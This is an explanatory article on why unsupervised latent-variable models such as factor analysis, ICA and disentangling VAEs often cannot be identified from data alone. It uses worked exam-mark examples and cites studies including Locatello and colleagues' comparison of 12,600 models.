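# Non-identifiability in unsupervised latent-variable models and how such models are validated without response variables

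## What does it mean that data cannot tell two models apart?

A latent-variable model is a statistical model that explains measured data in terms of quantities nobody measured. For example, a teacher with thirty pupils' exam marks in reading, spelling, algebra and geometry might notice that pupils who do well in one exam tend to do well in the others. A psychologist might suppose that each pupil has some verbal ability and some numerical ability, and that every mark is a mixture of the two plus luck. These abilities are latent variables (also called latent factors, or hidden states when they change over time), and the psychologist has to infer them from the marks.

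Unsupervised latent-variable models are used in psychology, signal processing and neuroscience, and recently in attempts to interpret language models. People fit them hoping the hidden quantities will be more meaningful than the raw measurements. But two quite different accounts of the hidden quantities can fit the data about equally well, and sometimes exactly equally well.

Each setting of a model's parameters, written θ, implies a probability distribution over everything that can be measured, called the observed distribution, P_θ. For the exams, it gives the probability of every possible combination of four marks. Fitting the model means looking for a θ whose observed distribution matches the recorded marks. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always give different observed distributions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable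 and structural-equation models*, write this as the condition that if P_θ1(x) = P_θ2(x) for every possible observation x, then θ1 = θ2. When a model is not identifiable, at least two different settings give the same observed distribution, and statisticians call such settings observationally equivalent.

### The smallest example

Suppose a pupil's mark on an exam depends on one ability, with no luck involved. Let x = a·z, where x is the mark measured from the class average, z is the pupil's ability, and a is how strongly the mark depends on ability. If ability is normally distributed across the class with mean 0 and variance s², then x is also normal, with mean 0 and variance a²s².

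A sharp exam given to a class of similar pupils (a = 2, s = 1) and a blunt exam given to a varied class (a = 1, s = 2) both produce marks with variance 4, so they are the same model of the data. For n marks, the log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, is −(n/2)·log(2πa²s²) − Σx²/(2a²s²), which depends on a and s only through their product. All positive pairs with a·s = 2 therefore fit exactly equally well, whatever the marks are and however many there are.

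The hidden values do change. A pupil two marks above average has ability 1 under the first setting and ability 2 under the second. With a = −2 the same pupil has ability −1, and the best pupil in the class has the lowest z. Some claims hold under all these settings. For example, a pupil four marks above average is always twice as far from average ability as a pupil two marks above. In general, the data support a claim about latent variables only if it holds under every observationally equivalent setting.

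An analyst can remove the ambiguity by convention, fixing s = 1 and requiring a > 0, which leaves a = 2 as the only answer. This is standard practice and harmless, as long as nobody reports s = 1 as a finding about the spread of ability.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the model's only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because that probability can be estimated from enough tosses. Suppose instead that a computer draws z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads when z is above zero. The chance of heads then depends only on μ/σ, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) both give heads about 84% of the time. Both models describe the same kind of data, heads and tails, but only the first is identifiable. Identifiability is therefore a property of the model, not of the data or the fitting method, and a better algorithm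 would not help.

Both examples use the same construction. Suppose x = f(z), and let h be any invertible function. If we take h(z) as the new latent variable and use a mixing function that first undoes h and then applies f, the output is still x. This counts as an alternative only if the model allows both the new function and the new distribution of latents. In the exam example, h is doubling, which the rule s = 1 excludes. The amount of ambiguity left therefore depends on the modelling assumptions.

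### Which ambiguities do harm

Few latent-variable models meet the strict definition. ICA splits mixed signals into statistically independent sources, but nothing fixes the order of those sources, and Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that strict identifiability is impossible there. The usual remedy is to group parameter settings into equivalence classes. A model is identifiable up to a class of transformations if all the settings that produce the same observed distribution differ only by a known kind of change, such as reordering. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) add in *ICE-BeeM* that, to be useful in practice, the class must be narrow enough to allow meaningful conclusions.

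How narrow the set of indistinguishable models must be depends on the claim. The first row of the table gives the true abilities of three pupils. The other rows give the values that an equally good model might produce, depending on which changes the model permits.

| Permitted change | What the two coordinates become | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | verbal; numerical | 1; 4 | 2; 1 | 4; 2 |
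| Order, sign and scale | 10 × numerical; −verbal | 40; −1 | 10; −2 | 20; −4 |
| One coordinate at a time | verbal cubed; numerical cubed | 1; 64 | 8; 1 | 64; 8 |
| Invertible linear mixing | verbal + numerical; verbal − numerical | 5; −3 | 3; 1 | 6; 2 |
| Arbitrary nonlinear mixing | verbal + numerical; numerical + (verbal + numerical)² | 5; 29 | 3; 10 | 6; 38 |

Ambiguity in order, sign and scale does the least damage. One coordinate still follows verbal ability and nothing else, and the step from Ben to Carla is still twice the step from Ana to Ben. Comparisons between factors are lost, such as "Ana is more numerical than verbal" or "verbal ability varies more". *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) explains why order and sign generally cannot be recovered. For example, nothing determines whether the horizontal position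 of an object in a picture should run from left to right or from right to left. When the hidden variables cause one another, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) allows only reorderings that carry the arrows of the causal graph along with the variables.

A separate nonlinear change to each coordinate preserves less. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat this ambiguity as unavoidable when the mixing function is unrestricted, since that function can absorb any invertible change to a single variable. The first coordinate still represents verbal ability and only that, and the change either keeps the ranking of pupils or reverses it. But the distances between pupils change. After cubing, the step from Ben to Carla is eight times the step from Ana to Ben. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) say in *Variational Autoencoders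 and Nonlinear ICA* that this ambiguity may be inconsequential in many applications. That is right if the goal is to say what a factor tracks, but wrong if the goal is to compare averages. A group with abilities 1 and 4 has a mean of 2.5, below a group with 3 and 3. Cubing the values gives means of 32.5 and 27, which reverses the order of the groups. The same reversal could affect a study that compares the average of a learned factor between patients and controls.

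After invertible linear mixing, a single coordinate need not correspond to a single ability. In the table, Ana now scores above Ben on the first coordinate, although Ben has more verbal ability, and neither coordinate follows either ability. No information is lost, since half the sum of the two new coordinates gives back the verbal scores 1, 2 and 4. But someone could find that formula by linear regression only if they already had verbal scores for a few pupils. The data can therefore support claims about the whole set of factors, including which properties can be computed from them by a linear formula, but not claims about single factors. Rotations and reflections are a special case of linear mixing that also preserves distances, so they don't change which pupils resemble each other. Classical factor analysis determines its factors only up to a rotation.

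Under arbitrary nonlinear mixing, almost nothing about the factors can be interpreted. The two new numbers jointly determine the two old ones, so the change preserves whether two pupils differ and, if it is continuous, the number of factors. Directions, distances, clusters and the meaning of a coordinate all depend on which equivalent solution the fitting procedure happened to reach, even though the model may predict marks perfectly.

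### Too little data, or data of the wrong kind

A similar but milder problem often arises when a model is identifiable but there is too little data to distinguish between parameter values. Suppose the ordinary coin's probability of heads is either 0.50 or 0.51. In 100 tosses, the two values predict 50 and 51 heads, but chance alone moves the count by about 5, so the likelihood is almost the same for both. In 10,000 tosses, they predict 5,000 and 5,100 heads, with chance variation of about 50, and the data begin to separate them. After a million tosses, the two values are easy to tell apart.

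The simulated coin has the same probability of heads whether (μ, σ) is (1, 1) or (3, 3), so even a million tosses cannot tell the two settings apart. This is a failure in principle, because it persists with infinite data. Only a different model or a different kind of measurement, such as observing z itself, can fix it.

On a modest data set the two problems have the same symptoms: wide uncertainty, and estimates that depend on where the search starts. Collecting more data can help separate them, because the uncertainty keeps shrinking if the problem was too little data but not if the parameters are non-identifiable. When the model is simple enough, algebra is a better test. Adding a prior, a preference for some parameter values set before seeing the data, makes a computer return a single answer in either case. For (μ, σ), though, the data determine only the ratio, and the choice among pairs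 with that ratio comes from the prior alone.

### What a response variable provides

In other branches of statistics, researchers can tell how well an imperfect model performs. In supervised learning, they can do this because the correct answers have been measured. Suppose a school wants to predict final grades, the response variable, from earlier marks. It fits a model on 200 pupils, predicts the grades of 50 others, and counts the wrong predictions. The error rate on these new cases measures the model's success, and the school can also use it to choose between rival methods.

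Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in the chapter *Unsupervised Learning* of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, call supervised learning "learning with a teacher". Analysts can measure its lack of success by the expected loss, meaning the average penalty for wrong answers, and estimate that loss by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data and predicts it. Unsupervised learning has only the inputs, and Hastie et al. find no comparable direct measure of success for it. They blame the large number of competing methods on this lack, since "effectiveness is a matter of opinion and cannot be verified directly". James et al., in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, describe the goal of unsupervised learning as discovering interesting things about the measurements, but there are no correct answers for checking whether a finding is interesting.

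The textbook claim is a little too strong if taken literally. A latent-variable model assigns probabilities to data, so an analyst can score it on new pupils' marks. But that score only measures how well the model predicts the distribution of marks. The settings a = 2, s = 1 and a = 1, s = 2 get identical scores on every new class, and the pupils' abilities are never observed.

Liu, Smirnov and colleagues (2016) ran into this problem with wine data in *MetICA*. They fermented the same Chardonnay grape must with fifteen yeast strains, three times each, and obtained 2,700 chemical signals from each of the 45 wines. They then used ICA to split the signals into independent sources. A prediction error would have helped them decide which sources to trust, but, as they noted, ICA has no target to predict. Instead, they resampled the wines and checked how stable the sources were, which is a different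 kind of evidence from predictive accuracy.

The lack of a response variable to check against matters more because unsupervised methods almost always return a result. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) point out that K-means, a common algorithm for sorting cases into K groups, returns K groups whether or not the data contain any. They also find no consensus on how to measure the accuracy of an interpretation, even where methods for checking predictions are well established.

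### Consistent and correct

Whether a model's factors should match across two fits is a separate question from whether they are right, and Nelson and colleagues define each one. The distinction matters when there are no known correct answers to check against, because it is then tempting to fit the model twice and compare the factors instead.

A model has statistical identifiability if any two of its best fits, given unlimited data, produce the same latent values up to a permitted class of transformations. It has structural identifiability if every best fit matches the factors that generated the data, up to the same class. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because fits that all match the true factors must match one another, but the reverse does not hold. Nelson and colleagues also define approximate versions of both, which allow mismatches up to a tolerance ε.

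Their simplest counterexample has no latent variables. Suppose the truth is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and analysts fit a straight line by least squares. With unlimited data they all get the same line, y = x − 1/6, which is wrong. At x = 0, for example, it gives −1/6 when the true value is 0. Repeated fits of a latent-variable model can likewise agree on the best approximation that the model's assumptions allow, even if that approximation is wrong.

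The two ideas have separate histories. The statistical one descends from mathematical statistics and is close to the definition with P_θ. The structural one comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated a given distribution of observed variables. Their question presupposes that the true structure lies somewhere inside the model, which sits awkwardly with the statisticians' saying that all models are wrong. (Engineers who study dynamical systems use "structural identifiability" for something else again: whether perfect, noise-free measurements would fix a system's parameters.)

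If a model is identifiable and the process that generated the data belongs to it, then the fit on unlimited data is the truth, up to the permitted transformations. If the process lies outside the model, identifiability guarantees only that fits agree with one another. Writers on ICA have often used identifiability and truth interchangeably, and Nelson and colleagues suggest this is because most theorems about linear ICA assume that the data came from a linear mixture of independent sources. Without that assumption, a linear split into independent components is not guaranteed to exist.

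## Why does factor analysis leave a rotation undetermined, and how does ICA settle it?

The exam example, in which verbal and numerical ability lie behind every mark, is a small factor analysis. Psychologists developed the method in the first half of the twentieth century, and its standard form is one equation:

x = As + n

The vector x holds a pupil's marks, measured from the class average. The vector s holds the pupil's factors, modeled as independent Gaussian (normal) variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix A holds the loadings, the effects of each factor on each mark. The vector n holds the noise, a separate Gaussian variable for each exam.

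A sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so x is Gaussian with mean zero, and its covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances of the marks) describes its distribution completely. That matrix is AAᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variances, so the loadings affect the distribution only through AAᵀ. For any rotation matrix R, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so (AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ, and the loadings AR give the same distribution of marks as A. The factors that go with AR are Rᵀs. They meet the model's assumptions as well as s does, because the probability density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change.

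### Two stories about the same marks

Suppose x₁ is the mark on an arithmetic exam, x₂ is the mark on an exam of word problems, and

x₁ = 2s₁ + n₁
x₂ = s₁ + s₂ + n₂

So A has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). A psychologist might call s₁ numerical ability, since it helps with both exams, and s₂ reading, since it matters only for the word problems. Rotating by 45° gives new factors t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2, and the same marks become

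x₁ = √2·t₁ − √2·t₂ + n₁
x₂ = √2·t₁ + n₂

The rows of the loading matrix are now (√2, −√2) and (√2, 0). This time the psychologist might call t₁ general ability, which raises both marks equally, and t₂ carelessness in calculation, which lowers the arithmetic mark but doesn't affect the word-problem mark.

Without noise, the arithmetic mark has variance 2² + 0² = 4 in the original version and 2 + 2 = 4 in the rotated one. The word-problem mark has variance 1 + 1 = 2 in the original and 2 + 0 = 2 in the rotated one, and the covariance is 2 in both. Noise of variance 1 on each exam raises the variances to 5 and 3 in both versions. Ignoring noise, a pupil two marks above average on both exams has s = (1, 1) in the original version, which means the pupil is good at numbers and at reading. In the rotated version, the same pupil has t = (1.41, 0), which means high general ability and average carelessness.

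Every angle of rotation gives another such story. Hyvärinen and colleagues offer an intuitive reason: there are more unknowns than equations. Ten factors and ten exams need 100 loadings, but ten exams have only 55 distinct variances and covariances. The difference, 45, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions. Adding more exams doesn't remove the ambiguity. Two factors and ten exams need only 20 loadings, fewer than the 55 variances and covariances, but R still cancels out of AAᵀ.

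### Choosing a rotation by rule

In practice, analysts pick the rotation that gives the most readable table of loadings. Louis Leon Thurstone, one of the psychologists who developed factor analysis, asked for "simple structure", meaning as many loadings near zero as possible. The most popular rule today is varimax, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1958. It computes the variance of each factor's squared loadings and chooses the rotation that maximizes the sum of these variances. The sum is high when each factor has some large loadings and some very small ones.

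In the example, the squares of the original loadings are 4 and 1 for s₁, with variance 2.25, and 0 and 1 for s₂, with variance 0.25. The score is the sum of these variances, 2.5. The 45° rotation scores 1, and a different rotation reaches the highest possible score, 3.

| Loadings | Arithmetic | Word problems | Varimax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2; 0 | 1; 1 | 2.5 |
| Rotated by 45° | 1.41; −1.41 | 1.41; 0 | 1 |
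| Varimax | 1.95; 0.46 | 0.74; 1.20 | 3 |
| Varimax with Kaiser's scaling | 1.85; 0.77 | 0.54; 1.31 | 2.75 |

The last row comes from Kaiser's refinement, which gives every exam equal weight before rotating. The statistics program R applies it by default, so changing a software setting can change the factors.

All four rows fit any set of marks equally well. If the original loadings were the true ones, varimax would replace the true zero with 0.46, and the marks could not reveal the mistake. Under the Gaussian model, the choice of rotation is a convention, like fixing the spread of ability at 1, but it is riskier because people name rotated factors and then treat the names as discoveries. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace the formal result to Anderson and Rubin, who showed in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well, and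 quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi's reaction, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

Rohe and Zeng also find it odd that the textbooks reporting Anderson and Rubin's result go on to say that rotation often makes factors easier to interpret. It is hard to see why an arbitrary rotation would do this so well. Rohe and Zeng's explanation depends on dropping the assumption that the factors are Gaussian, which is also how ICA settles the rotation.

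### Independence holds more information than correlation

Two variables are uncorrelated if a linear function of one does not help predict the other. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. For jointly Gaussian variables the two conditions are equivalent, but in general independence is stronger. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, gives the example of a point that lands on (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, yet if the horizontal one is −1, the vertical one must be 0.

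Rotating these four points by 45° moves them to (±0.71, ±0.71). Each coordinate is then equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the value of the other. The covariance matrix is the same at every angle, but the coordinates are independent only at 45° and at quarter turns from it, which only swap the coordinates or flip their signs.

ICA uses this extra information. It models the data as x = As, with as many sources s as measurements x, and usually leaves out the noise. The sources must be independent and non-Gaussian. Most algorithms begin by whitening, a linear change that makes the data uncorrelated with unit variance. For the exam marks without noise, one way to do this is to set z₁ = x₁/2 and z₂ = x₂ − x₁/2. Whitening uses all the information in the covariance matrix, and the sources must then be a rotation or mirror image of z. Factor analysis cannot determine which one, but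 ICA looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates independent.

### Why at most one source may be Gaussian

The search has a unique answer only if mixing independent sources cannot produce signals that are also independent. Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich each published the relevant theorem in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent random variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian or constant.

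Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, outline the proof. It uses the characteristic function E[exp(iωu)], which determines the distribution of a variable u. Let Ψⱼ be the logarithm of this function for variable j, which has weight aⱼ in one sum and bⱼ in the other. Because the variables are independent, the logarithm of the joint characteristic function of the two sums is Σⱼ Ψⱼ(aⱼω₁ + bⱼω₂). If the two sums are also independent, this expression must split into a function of ω₁ plus a function of ω₂. For variables that appear in both sums, that can happen only when Ψⱼ is a polynomial, which is true only of Gaussians and constants. A Gaussian's Ψⱼ is quadratic and contributes an ω₁ω₂ term proportional to aⱼbⱼ times its variance. These terms cancel whenever the sums are uncorrelated, which is why Gaussian factors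 can rotate freely.

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, turned this into the theorem behind ICA. If the mixing matrix A is square and invertible, and the sources are independent and non-constant, then the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The theorem covers only linear mixing. When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is far too weak an assumption to identify the sources.

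An example with two unit-variance sources shows why ICA can allow one Gaussian source. Suppose an algorithm outputs y₁ = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ and y₂ = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂, and the outputs are independent. If s₁ is not Gaussian, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem requires a₁b₁ = 0. Independent outputs are also uncorrelated, so a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0, and therefore a₂b₂ = 0. Each source then appears in only one output, even if s₂ is Gaussian. Two or more Gaussian sources cannot be separated from one another, but the columns of A that belong to non-Gaussian sources are still unique, provided no two columns of A are proportional, as Wang and Seigal (2024) explain in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*.

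### The angle shows up in the kurtosis

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are compared with a Gaussian. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is E[y⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian. A uniform variable with variance 1 runs from −√3 to √3 and has E[y⁴] = 9/5, so its excess kurtosis is −1.2.

Mixing two independent sources of variance 1 at an angle θ gives y = cos θ·s₁ + sin θ·s₂, which also has variance 1. The excess kurtosis of y is cos⁴θ times that of s₁ plus sin⁴θ times that of s₂. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) uses a more general form of this rule for mixtures of independent variables. At 45° both weights are 1/4, so two uniform sources, each with excess kurtosis −1.2, give a mixture with excess kurtosis 2 × ¼ × (−1.2) = −0.6.

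| Angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two uniform sources | −1.2 | −1.05 | −0.75 | −0.6 | −0.75 | −1.05 | −1.2 |
| Two Gaussian sources | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mixing the uniform sources moves them towards the Gaussian value because, as the central limit theorem suggests, sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their parts. An algorithm can therefore find the sources by rotating the whitened data until the outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible, which happens at 0° or 90°. If the sources are Gaussian, the value is the same at every angle, so this method can't identify them.

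If the exam factors s₁ and s₂ were uniform, ICA could distinguish between the two explanations. General ability t₁ and carelessness t₂ would each have excess kurtosis −0.6, and they would be uncorrelated but not independent. When t₁ takes its highest possible value, 2.45, s₁ and s₂ must both be at their maximum, so t₂ must be 0. The 45° rotation would still reproduce the marks, but its factors would violate ICA's assumption of independence.

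Kurtosis is one of several measures of non-Gaussianity that algorithms can use, but a non-Gaussian source can have zero excess kurtosis. Its non-Gaussianity then has to be detected from other features of its distribution, such as skew.

### When varimax does find something

Rohe and Zeng explain varimax as a form of ICA. They apply it to each case's scores on the principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most. For these scores, the varimax criterion amounts to maximising fourth powers, that is, kurtosis. They prove that if the true factors are independent and all have heavier tails than a Gaussian, the best varimax rotation recovers them up to order and sign. The tail condition is fairly easy to meet, since it holds for any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, such as a topic that few newspaper articles cover. In their data on 300,000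 *New York Times* articles, plots of the components show long streaks, which varimax lines up with the axes.

Thurstone had already looked for such streaks by eye. He wrote that a plot with points spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". By Maxwell's theorem, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same from every angle, so in effect he was checking for non-Gaussian factors.

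This justifies varimax only for heavy-tailed factors. With two uniform sources, the outputs' excess kurtoses sum to −2.4 at the correct angle and −1.2 at 45°. Varimax maximizes this sum, so it would choose 45°, where the sources are most mixed. Even with suitable factors, the search can fail, since *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) describes the criterion as having various local solutions and spurious stationary points. Whether a varimax rotation is a finding therefore depends on what the analyst can justify assuming about the factors' distributions. Many applied uses of factor analysis assume the Gaussian model, which gives no basis for preferring one rotation over another.

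### What ICA leaves open

ICA leaves the order, sign and scale of the sources undetermined. Analysts fix the scale by convention, setting each source's variance to 1. Two sources then have eight equivalent solutions, from two orders and four combinations of signs, and ten sources have about 3.7 billion. These solutions all contain the same sources and differ only in order and sign, but analysts have to match the sources before comparing two runs of an ICA algorithm.

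Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that if the measurements contain noise, even knowing A exactly does not give the exact values of the sources, because no formula can remove the noise completely.

Gaussian sources can still sometimes be recovered if the data form a time series. Hyvärinen and colleagues list autocorrelation (how strongly a signal resembles its own recent past) and changing variance as other ways to identify a linear mixture. Suppose s₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value and s₂ has 0.1, and neither is related to the other's past. After a 45° rotation, t₁ now and t₂ one step earlier have a covariance of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4. The same lagged covariance is 0 for the true sources, so we can use it to detect the rotation. This fails if both sources have the same autocorrelations.

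### Nearly Gaussian sources

Under Comon's theorem, even slightly non-Gaussian sources are identifiable, but recovering them can take a very large sample. For example, if two sources each have an excess kurtosis of −0.06, a 45° mixture of them has −0.03, and the algorithm has to detect that difference. With 1,000 observations of nearly Gaussian data, chance alone moves the measured kurtosis by about 0.15. Reducing this error to 0.03, the size of the difference, would take about 27,000 observations. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, find a similar pattern for varimax: the sample size that guarantees recovery grows with the inverse square of the excess kurtosis as it approaches zero. Under this guarantee, an excess kurtosis ten times smaller calls for a hundred times as many observations, though they don't know whether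 fewer would do. In small samples, an ICA of such sources may return an almost arbitrary rotation without any warning.

### Dependent sources

Comon defined ICA as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. The search returns components whether or not independent sources exist. Suppose verbal and numerical ability have a correlation of 0.5 across pupils. ICA algorithms that whiten the data return only uncorrelated components, so no rotation can recover both abilities, however many pupils sit the exams.

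The rotation can also remain undetermined when the sources are uncorrelated but dependent. If the pair (s₁, s₂) is uniformly distributed over a disc, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of −1, so neither is Gaussian. But the disc looks the same after any rotation, and the kurtosis is −1 at every angle. Non-Gaussianity therefore determines the rotation only when combined with independence or something close to it.

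Ribot and colleagues prove that A can generally be identified if the sources are pairwise mean independent, which means that knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of any other, although it may change the spread. This condition is weaker than full independence. For example, two sound sources that tend to get loud at the same moments can satisfy it. They also prove that if the condition fails for even one ordered pair of sources, identifiability is generally lost. In their simulations, algorithms that assumed full independence sometimes did worse than one that assumed only the weaker condition. This may partly explain why Hyvärinen reports that ICA often works well on components that are far from independent.

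The disc is one exception to "generally", and the pair of uniform sources is another. Together the two sources fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45°. For any value of one coordinate, the other is spread evenly around zero, so the diamond satisfies mean independence too. Mean independence is therefore not enough to reject the 45° explanation of the exam marks, though full independence is. Under mean independence, kurtosis-type statistics can identify the sources only if their kurtoses all differ.

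### More sources than sensors

Suppose two microphones record three speakers, with x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃. If both microphones read 3, then (s₁, s₂, s₃) might be (0, 0, 3), (3, 3, 0) or (1, 1, 2), so the sources cannot be recovered even if the mixing matrix A is known exactly. A may still be identifiable, so Wang and Seigal treat recovering the matrix and recovering the sources as separate problems. If none of the sources is Gaussian, A is identifiable as long as no two of its columns are proportional.

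A single Gaussian source does no harm when there are as many sensors as sources, but when there are more sources than sensors it can leave the mixing matrix undetermined too. Wang and Seigal give an example with two microphones. Let e₁ and e₂ be exponential variables and g₁ and g₂ standard Gaussians, all independent, and let the recordings be x₁ = e₁ + g₁ + g₂ and x₂ = e₂ + 2g₂. One possible set of sources is e₁ + g₁, e₂ and the Gaussian g₂, which reaches the second microphone twice as strongly as the first. Another is e₁, e₂ − g₁ + g₂ and the Gaussian g₁ + g₂, which reaches both microphones equally. Both sets produce the same recordings, and the sources in each are independent, in the second set because g₁ + g₂ and g₂ − g₁ are independent Gaussians.

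More sensors make it possible to identify the mixing of more sources. Wang and Seigal prove that, for a typical mixing matrix and at most one Gaussian source, ten sensors are enough to identify the mixing of up to 45 sources, but identification is no longer guaranteed with 47 or more. Even with eleven sources, though, ten sensors are too few to recover how loud each source is at a given moment.

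## What changes when the factors are mixed nonlinearly?

In linear ICA, a wrong rotation produces outputs that depend on one another, and an algorithm can detect this dependence. But many mixtures are nonlinear. For example, the brightness of a pixel in a photograph depends on an object's position, its size and the direction of the light, but it is not a weighted sum of them. Nonlinear ICA therefore replaces the mixing matrix with a function, x = f(s), where the sources s are independent and f can be any smooth invertible function. Independence alone then no longer identifies the sources, because there are infinitely many ways to turn the same data into independent components.

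### Independence is too easy to achieve

In 1952, Georges Darmois gave a method, which Hyvärinen and colleagues describe, for constructing independent components from any two measurements, such as marks on two exams. The first component is the mark on the first exam, x₁. The second is each pupil's rank on the other exam among pupils with the same first mark, or g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁). Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 within every such group, so a pupil's first mark carries no information about the rank. The two components are independent and together determine both marks, even though the first is just a raw exam mark.

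The recipe also works if we start from a function of the two marks, such as their total. Suppose numerical ability and reading are independent, each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we can work out both from the marks. The first new factor is a pupil's rank on the total of the two abilities. The second is the pupil's rank on numerical ability among pupils with the same total.

| Pupil | Numerical; reading | Total | Rank on total | Numerical rank among pupils with the same total |
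|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0.2; 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Ella | 0.6; 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Finn | 0.8; 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The two ranks are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the original abilities. In the linear case, ICA could reject the general-ability explanation because the abilities were uniformly distributed, which made the rotated factors dependent. Here a version of general ability has exactly the right distribution, and no assumption about non-Gaussian sources can exclude it. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized the construction slightly in 1999, and later papers usually cite them for showing that nonlinear ICA is not identifiable.

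### A twist that leaves no trace

Most modern models make the problem worse by assuming Gaussian factors. Suppose we plot each case as a point (z₁, z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal factors. We then rotate each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, such as 90° per unit of distance. Points near the center barely move, and points further out turn through larger angles.

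| True factors | Distance | Rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 45° | (0.35, 0.35) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 90° | (0, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 180° | (−2, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 270° | (0, −3) |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 360° | (4, 0) |

The twist does not change the distribution of the factors. Each point has a distance r from the origin and a direction φ. For two independent standard normals, φ is equally likely to be any angle, whatever r is. The twist keeps r fixed and adds 90° × r to φ. It therefore rotates all points at the same distance by the same angle, which leaves their directions uniformly distributed. So r and the new direction have the same joint distribution as r and φ, and the new factors are again two independent standard normals.

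In these models, the decoder is the function that turns factors into data. As with any invertible change to the factors, the new decoder undoes the twist and then applies the original decoder f. For a case with true factors (1, 0), the new decoder rotates the new factors (0, 1) back by 90° and produces f(1, 0), as the original model does. The two models therefore give every data set the same likelihood.

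The new factors are much harder to interpret because their relation to the true ones changes with distance. At distance 1 the second new factor equals the first true one, while at distance 2 the first new factor equals the first true one with its sign reversed. Cases that differ only in the first true factor lie on a straight line in the original plot but on a spiral in the new one. The rate of 90° per unit is arbitrary, and any other rule linking the angle to the distance gives another model that fits equally well.

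### Twelve thousand models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this. For two or more independent factors with any density, including uniform and Gaussian, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions that keep the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one, almost everywhere. Suppose a method finds a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate follows one true factor. The same data could have come from a second model whose factors each depend on all the factors of the first. The method uses only the data, so it gives the same answer for both models, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

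The theorem concerns arbitrary models, but real pictures might have some special structure that a method with the right built-in preferences (inductive biases) might find. Researchers had already claimed to do this with several variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks in which an encoder infers latent variables from data and a decoder turns latent variables back into data. Each variant changed the training objective to try to make the latent coordinates independent.

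Locatello and colleagues tested six of these methods on seven image data sets with known factors. For each method and data set, they trained models with six strengths of the added penalty and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. They then compared the learned coordinates with the true factors using six disentanglement scores.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently best, and no rule for setting the penalty worked across data sets. (The six strengths were fixed in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.)

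Someone with labels could still train many models and keep the best, but a researcher who doesn't know the true factors needs another way to choose. Locatello and colleagues looked at quantities that need no labels, such as how accurately the model reconstructs its inputs, and found no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. They also tried reusing settings from elsewhere, picking the best setting according to one seed, one score and one data set and comparing it with a randomly chosen model. By chance alone, the chosen setting would win about half of these comparisons.

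| Where the chosen setting was tried | How often it did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same score, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% |

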